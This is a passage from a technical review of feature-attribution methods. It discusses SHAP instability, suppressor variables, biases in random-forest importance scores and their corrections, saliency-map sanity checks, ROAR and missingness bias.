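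Faithfulness and stability also serve different purposes. A description of one model should change when the model changes, and Caraker and colleagues say their result is not a criticism of SHAP. The instability is also not attribution bias, because interchangeable features have equal scores when averaged over training runs. The theorem is a reason not to treat the ranking from a single run as a fact about the data.

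The proposed remedy is to average SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models and to report ties. In the simulations, this cut reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%. It gives little help to an auditor who has to judge one deployed model, because the average describes all the retrained models together.

The preprint also estimates how unequal the scores can get in gradient boosting. If the first tree splits on one of two features with correlation $\rho$, only the part of the other feature that the first cannot predict is still useful, and that part has variance $1-\rho^2$. The authors assume that later splits divide in the same proportion, and that scores are proportional to the number of splits. The ratio of the two scores is then

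$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

or about 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. Out of 100 splits, the first feature would get 84 and the second 16.

Measured ratios were much smaller, so the paper replaces $\rho^2$ with $\alpha\rho^2$, where $\alpha$ is the share of a feature's signal that one tree captures. For trees with a single split, theory suggests an $\alpha$ of $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, and the best fit was 0.60. The measurements below are ratios of split counts in ensembles of 100 trees.

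| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |
| Corrected formula, $\alpha=0.60$ | 1.06 | 1.95 |
| Measured, depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| Measured, depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Measured, depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |

The correction works for single-split trees at high correlation but does badly for deep trees. In deep trees, the ratio is already large when the features are only weakly correlated, so something other than collinearity must produce most of it. The derivation also assumes a small learning rate, but these ensembles used a rate of 1. Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction, which overstates its accuracy at a correlation of 0.9.

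They checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically. The check exposed two inconsistencies in an earlier set of assumptions. It protects against errors in the logic but cannot show that the assumed split counts are realistic. The impossibility theorem does not depend on those counts.

### Suppressors

Suppressors are a harder case because researchers disagree about their correct score even when the data and the model are fully known. The standard example comes from a 2014 paper by Stefan Haufe and colleagues. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) work out how various methods handle it in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give it a medical interpretation in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, where a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while blood pressure depends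 on age.

Let $y$ be $+1$ for patients with the disease and $-1$ for the rest, in equal numbers, and let $\eta$ be the effect of age on blood pressure, normal with mean 0 and variance 1 and independent of $y$. The features are

$$x_1=y+\eta\ \text{(blood pressure)},\qquad x_2=\eta\ \text{(age)}.$$

Age alone predicts the disease no better than chance, while blood pressure alone predicts it correctly 84% of the time. The model $f(x)=x_1-x_2$ is always right, because it subtracts the effect of age and leaves $y$. This best model gives age and blood pressure weights of equal size and opposite sign. If the second feature were $\eta/3$, its weight would be $-3$, and it would rank first by gradient magnitude.

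Suppose a young patient has the disease and $\eta=-1$, so her features are $x_1=0$ and $x_2=-1$. Her blood pressure is average, which is high for her age, and the model correctly outputs 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros gives blood pressure a score of 0 and age a score of 1. Interventional SHAP gives the same scores, and observational SHAP gives each feature one half. Across all patients, permutation importance is 4 for blood pressure and 2 for age.

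Haufe and colleagues consider such scores for age wrong for most purposes people have in mind. They propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Without this requirement, a doctor who knows that age has no bearing on the disease might reject a perfect model, and a researcher might look for a biological link that doesn't exist. In a hiring model, the same high score for sex might mean that the model discriminates or that it removes an effect of sex from some other measurement.

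The opposing view is that the model does use age, and that an attribution should report it. An engineer would want to know that if a software fault scrambled the ages, this model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 76%, below what blood pressure achieves alone. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues agree in *Feature salience* (2026) that an optimal model must use a suppressor to remove noise from other features. Haufe and colleagues concede that developers may need a list of all the features a model uses, for example to drop the rest. Chen and colleagues hold that the right attribution depends on the application, which allows for both views.

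Part of the dispute is about what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Haufe and colleagues point out that the output of a model like this one is independent of the suppressor. If a patient's age effect rises by 1, her blood pressure also rises by 1, and the prediction stays the same. But the prediction changes if a clerk enters the wrong age and the right blood pressure. Interventional SHAP and permutation importance measure responses to this second kind of change, which alters the record but not the patient.

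A nonzero score for age is therefore correct as a measure of use and of need, but biased as a measure of association. No score for age can satisfy both the minimal condition of Reyero Lobo and colleagues and the condition that Haufe and colleagues propose. The first requires a nonzero score for any feature that adds to what the others provide, as age does, while the second requires a score of zero for age.

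Some methods give the suppressor zero. The Pattern method, for instance, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age. But it can also give a high score to a feature the model ignores, if that feature correlates with the output. Deleting features to see whether accuracy drops doesn't resolve whether age should score zero, since deleting age makes the predictions worse.

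Real suppressors are also rarely unrelated to the target. Age, for example, usually has some relation to disease. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that once a suppressor is even slightly predictive on its own, its correct importance is no longer clear.

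## Simulated data in which the right importance is known

Simulations can test importance scores against a known answer in cases the theorems don't cover, such as features with many categories, random forests with their usual resampling, and proposed corrections. The results hold only for the simulated designs.

### Features with different numbers of values

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, ran the best-known of these experiments. They generated 120 rows with a binary outcome and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one version, the outcome was decided by a coin toss, so no feature mattered. In the other, the outcome depended only on the binary feature, and was 1 with probability $0.5-r$ in one category and $0.5+r$ in the other, with $r$ between 0.05 and 0.2. They repeated each version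 1,000 times, using both the standard R implementation of random forests and an alternative described below.

With no signal, a fair score would treat the five features alike, but impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and the features with many categories. The theorems about split points don't cover a feature with 20 categories in a sample this small, but its number of possible splits suggests that it would be favoured. With 120 rows, a continuous feature has 119 possible splits, and a feature with 20 categories has up to $2^{19}-1$, or 524,287.

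At $r=0.2$, the outcome is 1 for 30% of rows in one category of the binary feature and for 70% in the other. Despite this large difference, the feature's average impurity importance was only slightly higher than with no signal, and the score did not identify it as relevant.

Permutation importance, by contrast, gave irrelevant features scores close to zero on average, so it was not biased in the sense of having a systematic error. But the spread of its scores across runs grew with the number of categories. A forest splits on many-valued features more often and closer to the root, where shuffling a feature changes the predictions for more rows. An irrelevant feature with 20 categories can therefore get a large positive or negative score by chance. An analyst has one dataset rather than 1,000, and such a feature can easily come first in a single ranking.

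The table shows how often the binary feature had the highest permutation importance. "Conditional inference" is the alternative forest.

| Forest and sampling of rows | $r=0.05$ | $r=0.10$ | $r=0.15$ | $r=0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with replacement | 0.194 | 0.413 | 0.701 | 0.928 |
| Standard, without replacement | 0.186 | 0.400 | 0.710 | 0.919 |
| Conditional inference, with replacement | 0.324 | 0.648 | 0.910 | 0.989 |
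| Conditional inference, without replacement | 0.370 | 0.729 | 0.943 | 0.994 |

Picking one of the five features at random would succeed 20% of the time, so the standard forest did no better than guessing at the weakest signal. Part of the difficulty is noise in the data. At $r=0.05$, the two groups of about 60 rows differ by 10 percentage points on average, but chance alone gives that difference a standard deviation of about 9 points. No method could reliably find the binary feature in such data, but 0.370 is still almost twice 0.194.

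These figures are for unscaled scores. By default, the standard software divides each score by an estimate of its variability, which raised 0.194 to 0.234. Strobl and colleagues advise against interpreting the size of the scaled scores because it depends on the number of trees.

The bias toward many-valued features also made predictions worse. At $r=0.2$, the lowest achievable error rate is 30%. The standard forest misclassified 40% of new rows, and the conditional inference forest without replacement misclassified 34%.

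### The effect of sampling with replacement

Each tree in a standard random forest trains on a bootstrap sample of $n$ rows drawn with replacement from the original $n$. Some rows appear two or three times, and about 37% don't appear at all. Strobl and colleagues found that this sampling favours features with many categories even when the method for choosing splits is unbiased.

To isolate the effect, they left out the forest and ran chi-squared tests of association between irrelevant features and the outcome. In the original samples, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. In bootstrap samples of the same data, the p-values shifted towards zero, and the shift was larger for features with more categories.

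For an irrelevant feature with $K$ categories and a binary outcome, the chi-squared statistic averages about $K-1$, because any sample departs a little from perfect independence by chance. Resampling keeps that departure and adds another of about the same size, which doubles the average to about $2(K-1)$. The average rises from 1 to 2 for a binary feature and from 19 to 38 for a feature with 20 categories, and these doubled values have p-values of 0.16 and about 0.006.

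Collecting more rows doesn't help, because the bootstrap sample grows with the original one. Drawing fewer rows without replacement makes the statistic average $K-1$ again, because the subsample is just a smaller sample from the same population. Strobl and colleagues drew 63.2% of the rows, the share of distinct rows in a typical bootstrap sample. In the standard forest, this change made almost no difference (see the table), because the unfair choice of splits has a much larger effect.

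### Four corrections

Conditional inference forests change how a tree chooses its splits. At each node, the algorithm tests every candidate feature for association with the outcome and picks the one with the smallest p-value. It then looks for a place to split that feature. The test takes the number of categories into account. For example, a chi-squared statistic of 7 has a p-value of 0.008 for a binary feature but 0.64 for a feature with ten categories, so a feature with many categories is no longer favored because it offers more possible splits. Strobl and colleagues recommend growing these forests on subsamples drawn without replacement and scoring features by permutation importance.

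Out-of-bag impurity importance, which Li and colleagues propose, leaves the trees alone and changes the rows used for scoring. It starts from their result that impurity importance is the covariance between the outcome and a feature's part of the prediction, $f_{T,k}$. For each tree $T$, the method takes the set $O_T$ of rows that the tree did not train on, sends each row down the tree, and adds up the changes in its prediction at splits on feature $k$. It multiplies that sum by the row's outcome and averages over the rows:

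$$\mathrm{Imp}^{\mathrm{oob}}_T(k)=\frac{1}{|O_T|}\sum_{i\in O_T} f_{T,k}(x_i)\,y_i.$$

An irrelevant feature's expected score is then zero, because the tree did not use these outcomes to choose its splits.

Recomputing the impurity reductions from the out-of-bag rows still credits irrelevant features, because an impurity reduction can't be negative, whichever rows one uses. For example, if two out-of-bag rows with outcomes 1 and 0 land on different sides of a split on an irrelevant feature, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0, and the feature gets credit. With Li and colleagues' formula, if the split raises the prediction by 0.3 on one side and lowers it by 0.3 on the other, the same two rows contribute $+0.15$ or $-0.15$, depending on which row lands on which side.

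Zhou and Hooker's unbiased measure also uses out-of-bag rows to calculate impurity at each node, though not only those rows. It gives results close to those of Li and colleagues' method but takes more computation.

Li and Melikechi change the data and leave the trees and the score as they are. They code the categories as whole numbers, add a separate random number between $-0.0001$ and $0.0001$ to each value, and train any tree ensemble on the result. A binary feature now has as many possible splits as a continuous one, and the split between 0 and 1 is still available because the noise is small. One can add the noise once before training or draw new noise for every tree.

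In their example $Y=X+Z+\varepsilon$, where plain impurity importance favoured $X$ by two to one, adding noise to $Z$ makes the shares converge to one half each. The scores in a fully grown tree still add up to the total variance of the outcome, so this correction spreads the undeserved importance evenly rather than removing it. An irrelevant feature will still score above zero, and the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. Out-of-bag scoring is better in this respect because it centres the scores of irrelevant features on zero.

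### How the corrections compare

Both comparisons below measure rankings by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature scores above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Li and Melikechi simulated 200 rows with 25 continuous and 25 binary features. Five features of each kind affected the outcome. The noise had the same variance as the signal. In the correlated settings, each continuous feature had a correlation of about 0.71 with one of the binary features. The entries are averages over 100 datasets.

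| Method | Independent, linear | Independent, nonlinear | Correlated, linear | Correlated, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random forest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Noise added once | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| New noise for each tree | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Zhou and Hooker's measure | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
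| XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| XGBoost, noise added once | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

An AUC of 0.80 hides a serious failure here. Suppose a method ranks the continuous features perfectly among themselves, does the same for the binary features, and places every continuous feature above every binary one. The relevant continuous features then rank above all 40 irrelevant features, but the relevant binary ones rank above only the 20 that are binary, so the AUC is 0.75. The plain forest's AUC was not much higher, and Li and Melikechi report that the forest regularly ranked all 25 continuous features first.

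They also fed the scores into a selection procedure that is supposed to keep the share of false discoveries below a chosen limit. With the plain forest, the procedure selected all 25 continuous features and no binary ones at all but the strictest limits. It therefore missed half of the relevant features, and 80% of its selections were false. Adding noise sharply reduced the false discoveries in all four settings.

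Adding noise hardly changed the feature rankings from XGBoost, an implementation of gradient boosting. The AUC fell slightly in three settings and rose slightly in the fourth, always by less than the standard deviation across datasets. One plausible reason is that boosted trees are usually shallow, so less noise variance ends up in the scores to begin with. Adding noise did help in the selection procedure, where XGBoost without added noise tended to exceed the limit on false discoveries and XGBoost with it performed best overall.

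The amount of noise made little difference: multiplying it by 1,000 or dividing it by 100 changed the forest's average AUC by at most 0.006. On real datasets, the forests with and without noise had about the same prediction error, with a median ratio of 1.00. The corrections differ more in running time. With 1,000 rows and matched settings, the plain forest took 1.2 seconds, the forest with noise 1.9, Zhou and Hooker's measure 7.0, and the conditional inference forest 363.

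Li and colleagues chose a harder test. They generated 1,000 rows with 50 features, the first with two values, the second with three, and so on up to 51. The five relevant features were always among the ten with the fewest values, the worst case for impurity importance. They also used 80 measurements from each of 3,912 regions of the fruit fly genome, generated an outcome from five of them, and shuffled the other 75 so that they carried no information. These are the AUCs for binary outcomes, by the minimum number of rows in a leaf.

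| Score | Simulated, 1 row | Simulated, 100 rows | Genomic, 1 row | Genomic, 100 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain impurity | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Impurity from out-of-bag rows alone | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Li and colleagues' out-of-bag score | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Zhou and Hooker's measure | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
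| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

With fully grown trees, plain impurity importance did far worse than guessing on the simulated data and only slightly better than guessing on the genomic data. Larger leaves alone improved it a great deal, as the theorem about leaf size suggests. The recomputed out-of-bag reductions were hardly better than the plain ones, for the reason given above. Permutation importance performed about as well as guessing throughout. Li and colleagues suspect that the forest predicted so poorly that shuffling even a relevant feature made little difference, and the score did improve when they strengthened the signal.

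They also simulated a numerical outcome with 100 times as much noise variance as signal variance. With fully grown trees, plain impurity importance had an AUC of 0.09, Li and colleagues' score 0.52, and Zhou and Hooker's measure 0.54. The corrections removed the preference for many-valued features but left almost nothing to rank by. (Li and colleagues write that their score was the best in every simulated setting, which isn't quite right given these last two figures, though the difference is too small to matter.)

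In each comparison, the researchers' own method performed best or nearly best, which is common when people design the tests for their own proposals. Both teams still found that uncorrected impurity importance does badly with deep forests, and that Zhou and Hooker's measure, which neither team invented, fixes much of the problem. Neither team solved the problem of correlated features. Li and Melikechi's best method scored 0.08 lower in the linear setting when features were correlated, and Li and colleagues leave the question to future work.

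### SHAP scores of trees

SHAP scores of a forest contain some of the same bias, as Loecher's Titanic example showed when passenger IDs received nonzero scores. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, derive a formula that makes the reason easy to see. For a fixed tree, the SHAP score of feature $i$ for one row is a weighted sum of the leaf values,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\ell}a_{i\ell}\,w_\ell,$$

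where $w_\ell$ is the prediction in leaf $\ell$. The weights $a_{i\ell}$ depend on the tree's splits, the row and the background data, but not on the leaf values. Each leaf value is an average of training outcomes, so noise in those outcomes goes straight into the scores.

Suppose a tree has a single split, on an irrelevant feature, that by chance separates the training rows into two equal groups with average outcomes of $+0.3$ and $-0.3$. Each row's SHAP score for this feature is $+0.3$ or $-0.3$, so the average absolute score is 0.3. Computing the scores on new rows gives the same average, because SHAP uses the model's predictions and never compares them with outcomes. Held-out rows correct impurity importance only because its formula multiplies the predictions by the new outcomes. Li and colleagues suggest that SHAP could use out-of-bag rows in a similar way.

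In their simulation with binary outcomes, SHAP's AUC was 0.55 with fully grown trees and 0.68 with leaves of at least 100 rows. That is much better than plain impurity importance in deep trees but worse than the out-of-bag score. The SHAP scores may still correctly measure how much the forest uses each feature, since the forest does split on irrelevant features.

Zhu and colleagues replace each SHAP score with an interval. They imagine adding a few rows with unknown outcomes to the leaves. If a leaf has $N$ training rows, of which $n$ belong to the class of interest, then adding $m$ rows could move its value anywhere between

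$$\frac{n}{N+m}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n+m}{N+m}.$$

If 20 of a leaf's 60 rows belong to the class, adding one row gives a proportion between 0.328 and 0.344. If the leaf has a single row, which belongs to the class, the range is 0.5 to 1. The user chooses the total number of extra rows, and the method finds the lowest and highest SHAP scores over all ways of distributing them among the leaves. A less pessimistic version averages over the possible distributions.

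A wide interval indicates that a score depends on very few training rows, as scores from deep trees often do. Zhu and colleagues propose using the intervals to debias the scores of uninformative features. But the method keeps the tree's splits fixed, so it can't undo the bias toward many-valued features in how those splits were chosen.

### Ten features, two of them correlated

The experiments so far concern the number of values a feature takes. Hooker and Mentch gave all their features the same distribution, uniform between 0 and 1, and varied the correlation between two of them. The outcome followed the rule

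$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\cdot x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\varepsilon,$$

with very little noise. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations.

When all the features were independent, the importance rankings from all three kinds of model matched the coefficients, including the tie among the first five. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the ranking from the linear models was still right. In the forests and neural networks, $x_1$ and $x_2$ ranked above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and frequently above $x_9$, which has a larger one. Ranking them above $x_9$ is a large error, because permutation importance in a linear model is proportional to the squared coefficient, so $x_9$ should score 44% higher than $x_1$.

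Hooker and Mentch attribute most of this to extrapolation, since shuffling one of two correlated features produces rows unlike the training data. They add that extrapolation alone doesn't explain why both scores rise when the features have equal effects. In their account, the correlation also concentrates the rows along a diagonal, which strengthens the combined signal of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and leads the trees to split on them more often.

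More data reduced the error but didn't always remove it. In a second experiment, they lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, which made their correct average rank 4, counting from the least important. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the number of rows from 100 to 5,000. With few rows, even a modest correlation pushed the two features above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, particularly when the score used out-of-bag rows. Adding rows eliminated this error for weak correlations, while for strong ones the average rank fell but never went below 5.

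They tried four alternatives on smaller datasets of 200 rows: conditional permutation, dropping the feature and refitting, permuting and refitting, and drawing conditional values and refitting. These agreed for all three kinds of model, and all of them lowered the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when the two were correlated, which also departs from the coefficients. At a correlation of 0.9, only about a fifth of the variance of $x_1$ is unpredictable from $x_2$, so a score that measures the information a feature adds would be proportional to about 0.2 for $x_1$ and to 0.25 for $x_7$, whose coefficient is half as large. Whether the forest's ranking or the conditional ranking is further from the truth depends on whether true importance is defined by the coefficient or by the information a feature adds.

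### A test for extrapolation

*TRIP*, published in July 2025, describes a test for extrapolation in random forests that can be run before trying a method that needs more computation. The test works as follows.

1. Add a baseline feature of random numbers to the data, and train the forest.
2. Shuffle one feature. For each shuffled row, find the training rows that share a leaf with it, and compute the average distance to them over all trees.
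3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline feature, which is independent of everything else.
4. For each row, subtract the baseline distance from the feature's distance, and average the differences.
5. Flip the signs of these differences at random many times, and count how often the average is at least as extreme as the real one. That share is the p-value.

If shuffling a feature moves rows into regions with little training data, those rows land in leaves that contain only distant training rows, and the p-value is small.

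In a simulation with eight features, 500 rows and a correlation of 0.75 between two features, the p-values for those two were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002. For the independent features, the median was well above 0.5. The test also detected two features that were uncorrelated but dependent, the sine and cosine of the same random angle. The test was less decisive at a weak correlation of 0.25, where the middle half of the p-values ran from about 0.3 to about 0.7 and the permutation scores were only slightly higher than the conditional ones.

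The simulation supports the claim that the test detects extrapolation, but it is weaker evidence that the flagged scores are wrong. The paper treats conditional permutation importance as the true answer, and ordinary and conditional scores differ for correlated features even without extrapolation. In the eight-feature design, if a model had learned the rule perfectly, each correlated feature would have an ordinary score of 2 and a conditional score of 0.875. Comparing the scores with those of the true function, as Hooker and Mentch did, would have separated this difference from extrapolation error.

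The test also fails when there are many features, because distances between points become similar in high dimensions. In simulations with 50 to 150 rows and up to 250 features, the p-values of dependent features rose with the number of features until the test no longer detected them. The suggested remedy is to combine correlated features into a few components before training, which reduced 630 genes to seven components in a prostate cancer dataset. The resulting scores describe groups of genes, but a biologist may want to know about individual genes.

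### From simulated data to real data

A simulation does not show which features the fitted model uses. The size of the bias also depends heavily on how the simulation is designed. In Li and colleagues' experiments alone, the AUC of plain impurity importance ranged from 0.09 to 0.97, depending on the features, the outcome and the leaf size. Someone with a new dataset can use these results to predict the direction of the error, but not whether it is large enough to change a decision.

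Li and Melikechi planted irrelevant features in real data by adding a shuffled copy of every feature to seven public datasets. A shuffled copy has the same values as the original but no connection to the outcome, so selecting one is always a mistake. In a chemistry dataset, the selection procedure with the plain forest selected 14.7 of the 41 copies on average, all of them continuous, although its limit on false discoveries was 10%. With noise added to the categorical features, it selected none. Across all seven datasets, the version with noise selected at most 0.2 copies on average.

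This is good evidence that the bias occurs outside simulated data. But shuffling also removes a copy's correlations with every other feature, so the test leaves out irrelevant features that correlate with relevant ones. The genomic experiment, where Li and colleagues also shuffled the irrelevant measurements, has the same limitation. Shuffled copies also can't show which real features a method wrongly rejects. In a thyroid dataset, both added noise and Zhou and Hooker's measure led the procedure to drop two features that Li and Melikechi consider clinically informative, including whether the patient was taking thyroxine.

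Good results in simulations may also fail to carry over to real data. In the bladder cancer data, Li and Melikechi ranked 425 features for 306 patients with 50 random seeds. The median rank of disease stage was 1 with added noise, 2.5 with Zhou and Hooker's measure, 36 with the plain forest, and 40.5 with the conditional inference forest. The conditional inference forest thus did no better than the plain forest, although it had clearly beaten it in all four of their simulated settings.

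Even here, the right rank is uncertain. Doctors know that stage predicts survival, so a rank near 40 looks too low for a measure of association. But some of the 423 microRNA measurements may contain much of the same information, and nobody knows whether stage should come first once they are available. This dataset also prompted Li and Melikechi to look for a correction, so it isn't an independent test of their method.

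## Tests that randomise the network or remove features

Analysts rarely know the correct attribution for a real network, but they can change something that ought to matter and compare the results before and after. In randomisation tests, they change the network and check whether its saliency maps change too. In removal tests, they delete the pixels with the highest scores and check how much the prediction worsens.

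### Random weights and random labels

By 2018 there were many saliency methods, and researchers often chose between them by how convincing the pictures looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that a method should pass before anyone uses it to debug a model.

The first test destroys what the network has learned, one layer at a time:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image with the trained network.
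2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

Randomising the layers took 17 steps in Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. In a variant, the researchers randomised a single layer and left the rest trained.

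The second test shuffles the training labels, so a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7. A new network then trains on these labels until it gets more than 95% of them right. It can do this only by memorising the images, and it does no better than guessing on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test with small networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

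They compared maps by the rank correlation of the pixel scores, once with signs and once with absolute values. For photographs, they added two measures of visual similarity: SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and a correlation based on the directions of edges. All four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero between a real map and a map of random numbers.

The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the two methods) hardly changed, however many layers were random. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the guided backpropagation maps with trained weights and with entirely random weights are virtually indistinguishable. Random labels altered the guided backpropagation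 maps, which still highlighted most of the digit.

For a photograph of a bird, the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the bird after several blocks of layers were randomised. The rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after randomisation also stayed high, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

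A small calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose that 80% of the pixels in an image of a digit are black (value 0) and the rest are white (value 1), and that we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients to get two maps. The black pixels score zero in both maps, so the rank correlation between the maps is about 0.98 for absolute scores, although it is zero for signed scores. Both maps look like the digit, even though they contain no information about a trained network.

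Adebayo and colleagues also applied an edge detector to the photographs. It uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, particularly those of guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues attribute part of the resemblance to convolution. In a network that applies one small filter, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may conclude that the network recognised the bird, when the outline came from edges in the photograph.

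The later proofs about modified backpropagation mostly support these results, since they explain why its maps depend so little on the last layers. Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that Grad-CAM passes is less certain, because by SSIM its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation. The comparison with random numbers doesn't show whether Grad-CAM passes, because two smooth heat maps may resemble each other more than either resembles noise.

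Passing is also a low bar. A method that drew new random numbers for every network would pass both tests.

### The objection about the choice of images

Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of images may have determined the outcome. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and an untrained network may also respond to it. The two maps then look alike even if the method describes both networks correctly. Photographs in ImageNet, which often contain one centred object, could have the same effect.

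In causal terms, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between maps over several tasks,

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(t\mid x),$$

where $S(x;M)$ is the map of image $x$ for model $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one. The 2018 test included only the ordinary task for each dataset.

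They then designed tasks for which a trained network should use only part of the image. In the first, the bottom half of a digit was missing half the time, and the network had to detect this. In the second, some images contained a digit and a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. The third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy.

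Guided backpropagation passed each time. Its maps highlighted the part that mattered when the network was trained, but covered both objects when the network was random. The plain gradient did equally well on the tasks with two objects, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation based on such tests.

This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the weights. It also fits the finding by Zheng and colleagues that details which don't activate the higher layers disappear from the map. But the evidence consists of example maps compared by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had criticised. Each example also explains only one class per network, so the experiments don't show whether explaining the baboon class instead would change the map.

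Both results can be right. Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks, and explicitly not as a verdict on existing methods. For the X-ray network, the guided backpropagation map is still useless as a check on training, because an untrained network produces the same map. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but argue that this requirement is too weak to show which of several methods is best.

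### Removing the top-ranked pixels

Removal tests do produce a ranking of methods. The usual version sorts the pixels by their scores, replaces them one after another, starting with the highest, and records the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the scores are accurate, confidence should fall quickly. With $f(x^{(k)})$ for the confidence after $k$ replacements, the result for one image is

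$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big],$$

which researchers then average over many images. For example, if confidence falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and then to 0.3, the result for two steps is $(0.4+0.7)/3$, or about 0.37. One can also begin with the lowest-ranked pixels, in which case a good method should produce a slow fall.

An image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence may fall because it has lost evidence or because the input is strange. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) identifies this shift from the training data as a major concern with tests that leave the model unchanged.

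In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which trains a new network on images with pixels removed so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. As Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues describe the method in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), one computes a map for every training image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels in each image, and trains a new network of the same design, from the same starting weights, on the altered images. A large drop in accuracy means that the removed pixels carried information the network could not recover from the remaining ones.

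With retraining, ROAR measures whether a network needs a pixel rather than whether the original network uses it, and retraining has the same effect on permutation importance. If a network uses only one of two identical pixels, a correct map ranks that pixel highest, but the map scores poorly on ROAR because the new network can use the other pixel. The pattern of removed pixels can also carry information. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a digit, replacing them with grey leaves a grey area in the shape of the digit, and a new network could learn to recognise the digit from that shape.

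ROAR also evaluates a method only as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular map is accurate. It requires a full training run for each fraction of pixels removed.

### Missingness bias

Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP also blank out features, so strange inputs affect the scores as well as the tests of them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) named this problem. In its experiments, blacking out parts of images shifted the predictions towards unrelated classes, and the network used the visible parts less effectively. LIME explanations became inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

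Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied the effect in medical models in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. One of their classifiers correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blanked patches unrelated to the tumour. The shift towards "healthy" persisted across scans even when they kept the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

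To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class for blanked inputs and for clean ones:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of blanked ones. The measure is zero if the shares don't change. For a sense of scale, suppose a model calls half of all clean scans healthy and 78% of the blanked ones. With natural logarithms, the bias is then about 0.17.

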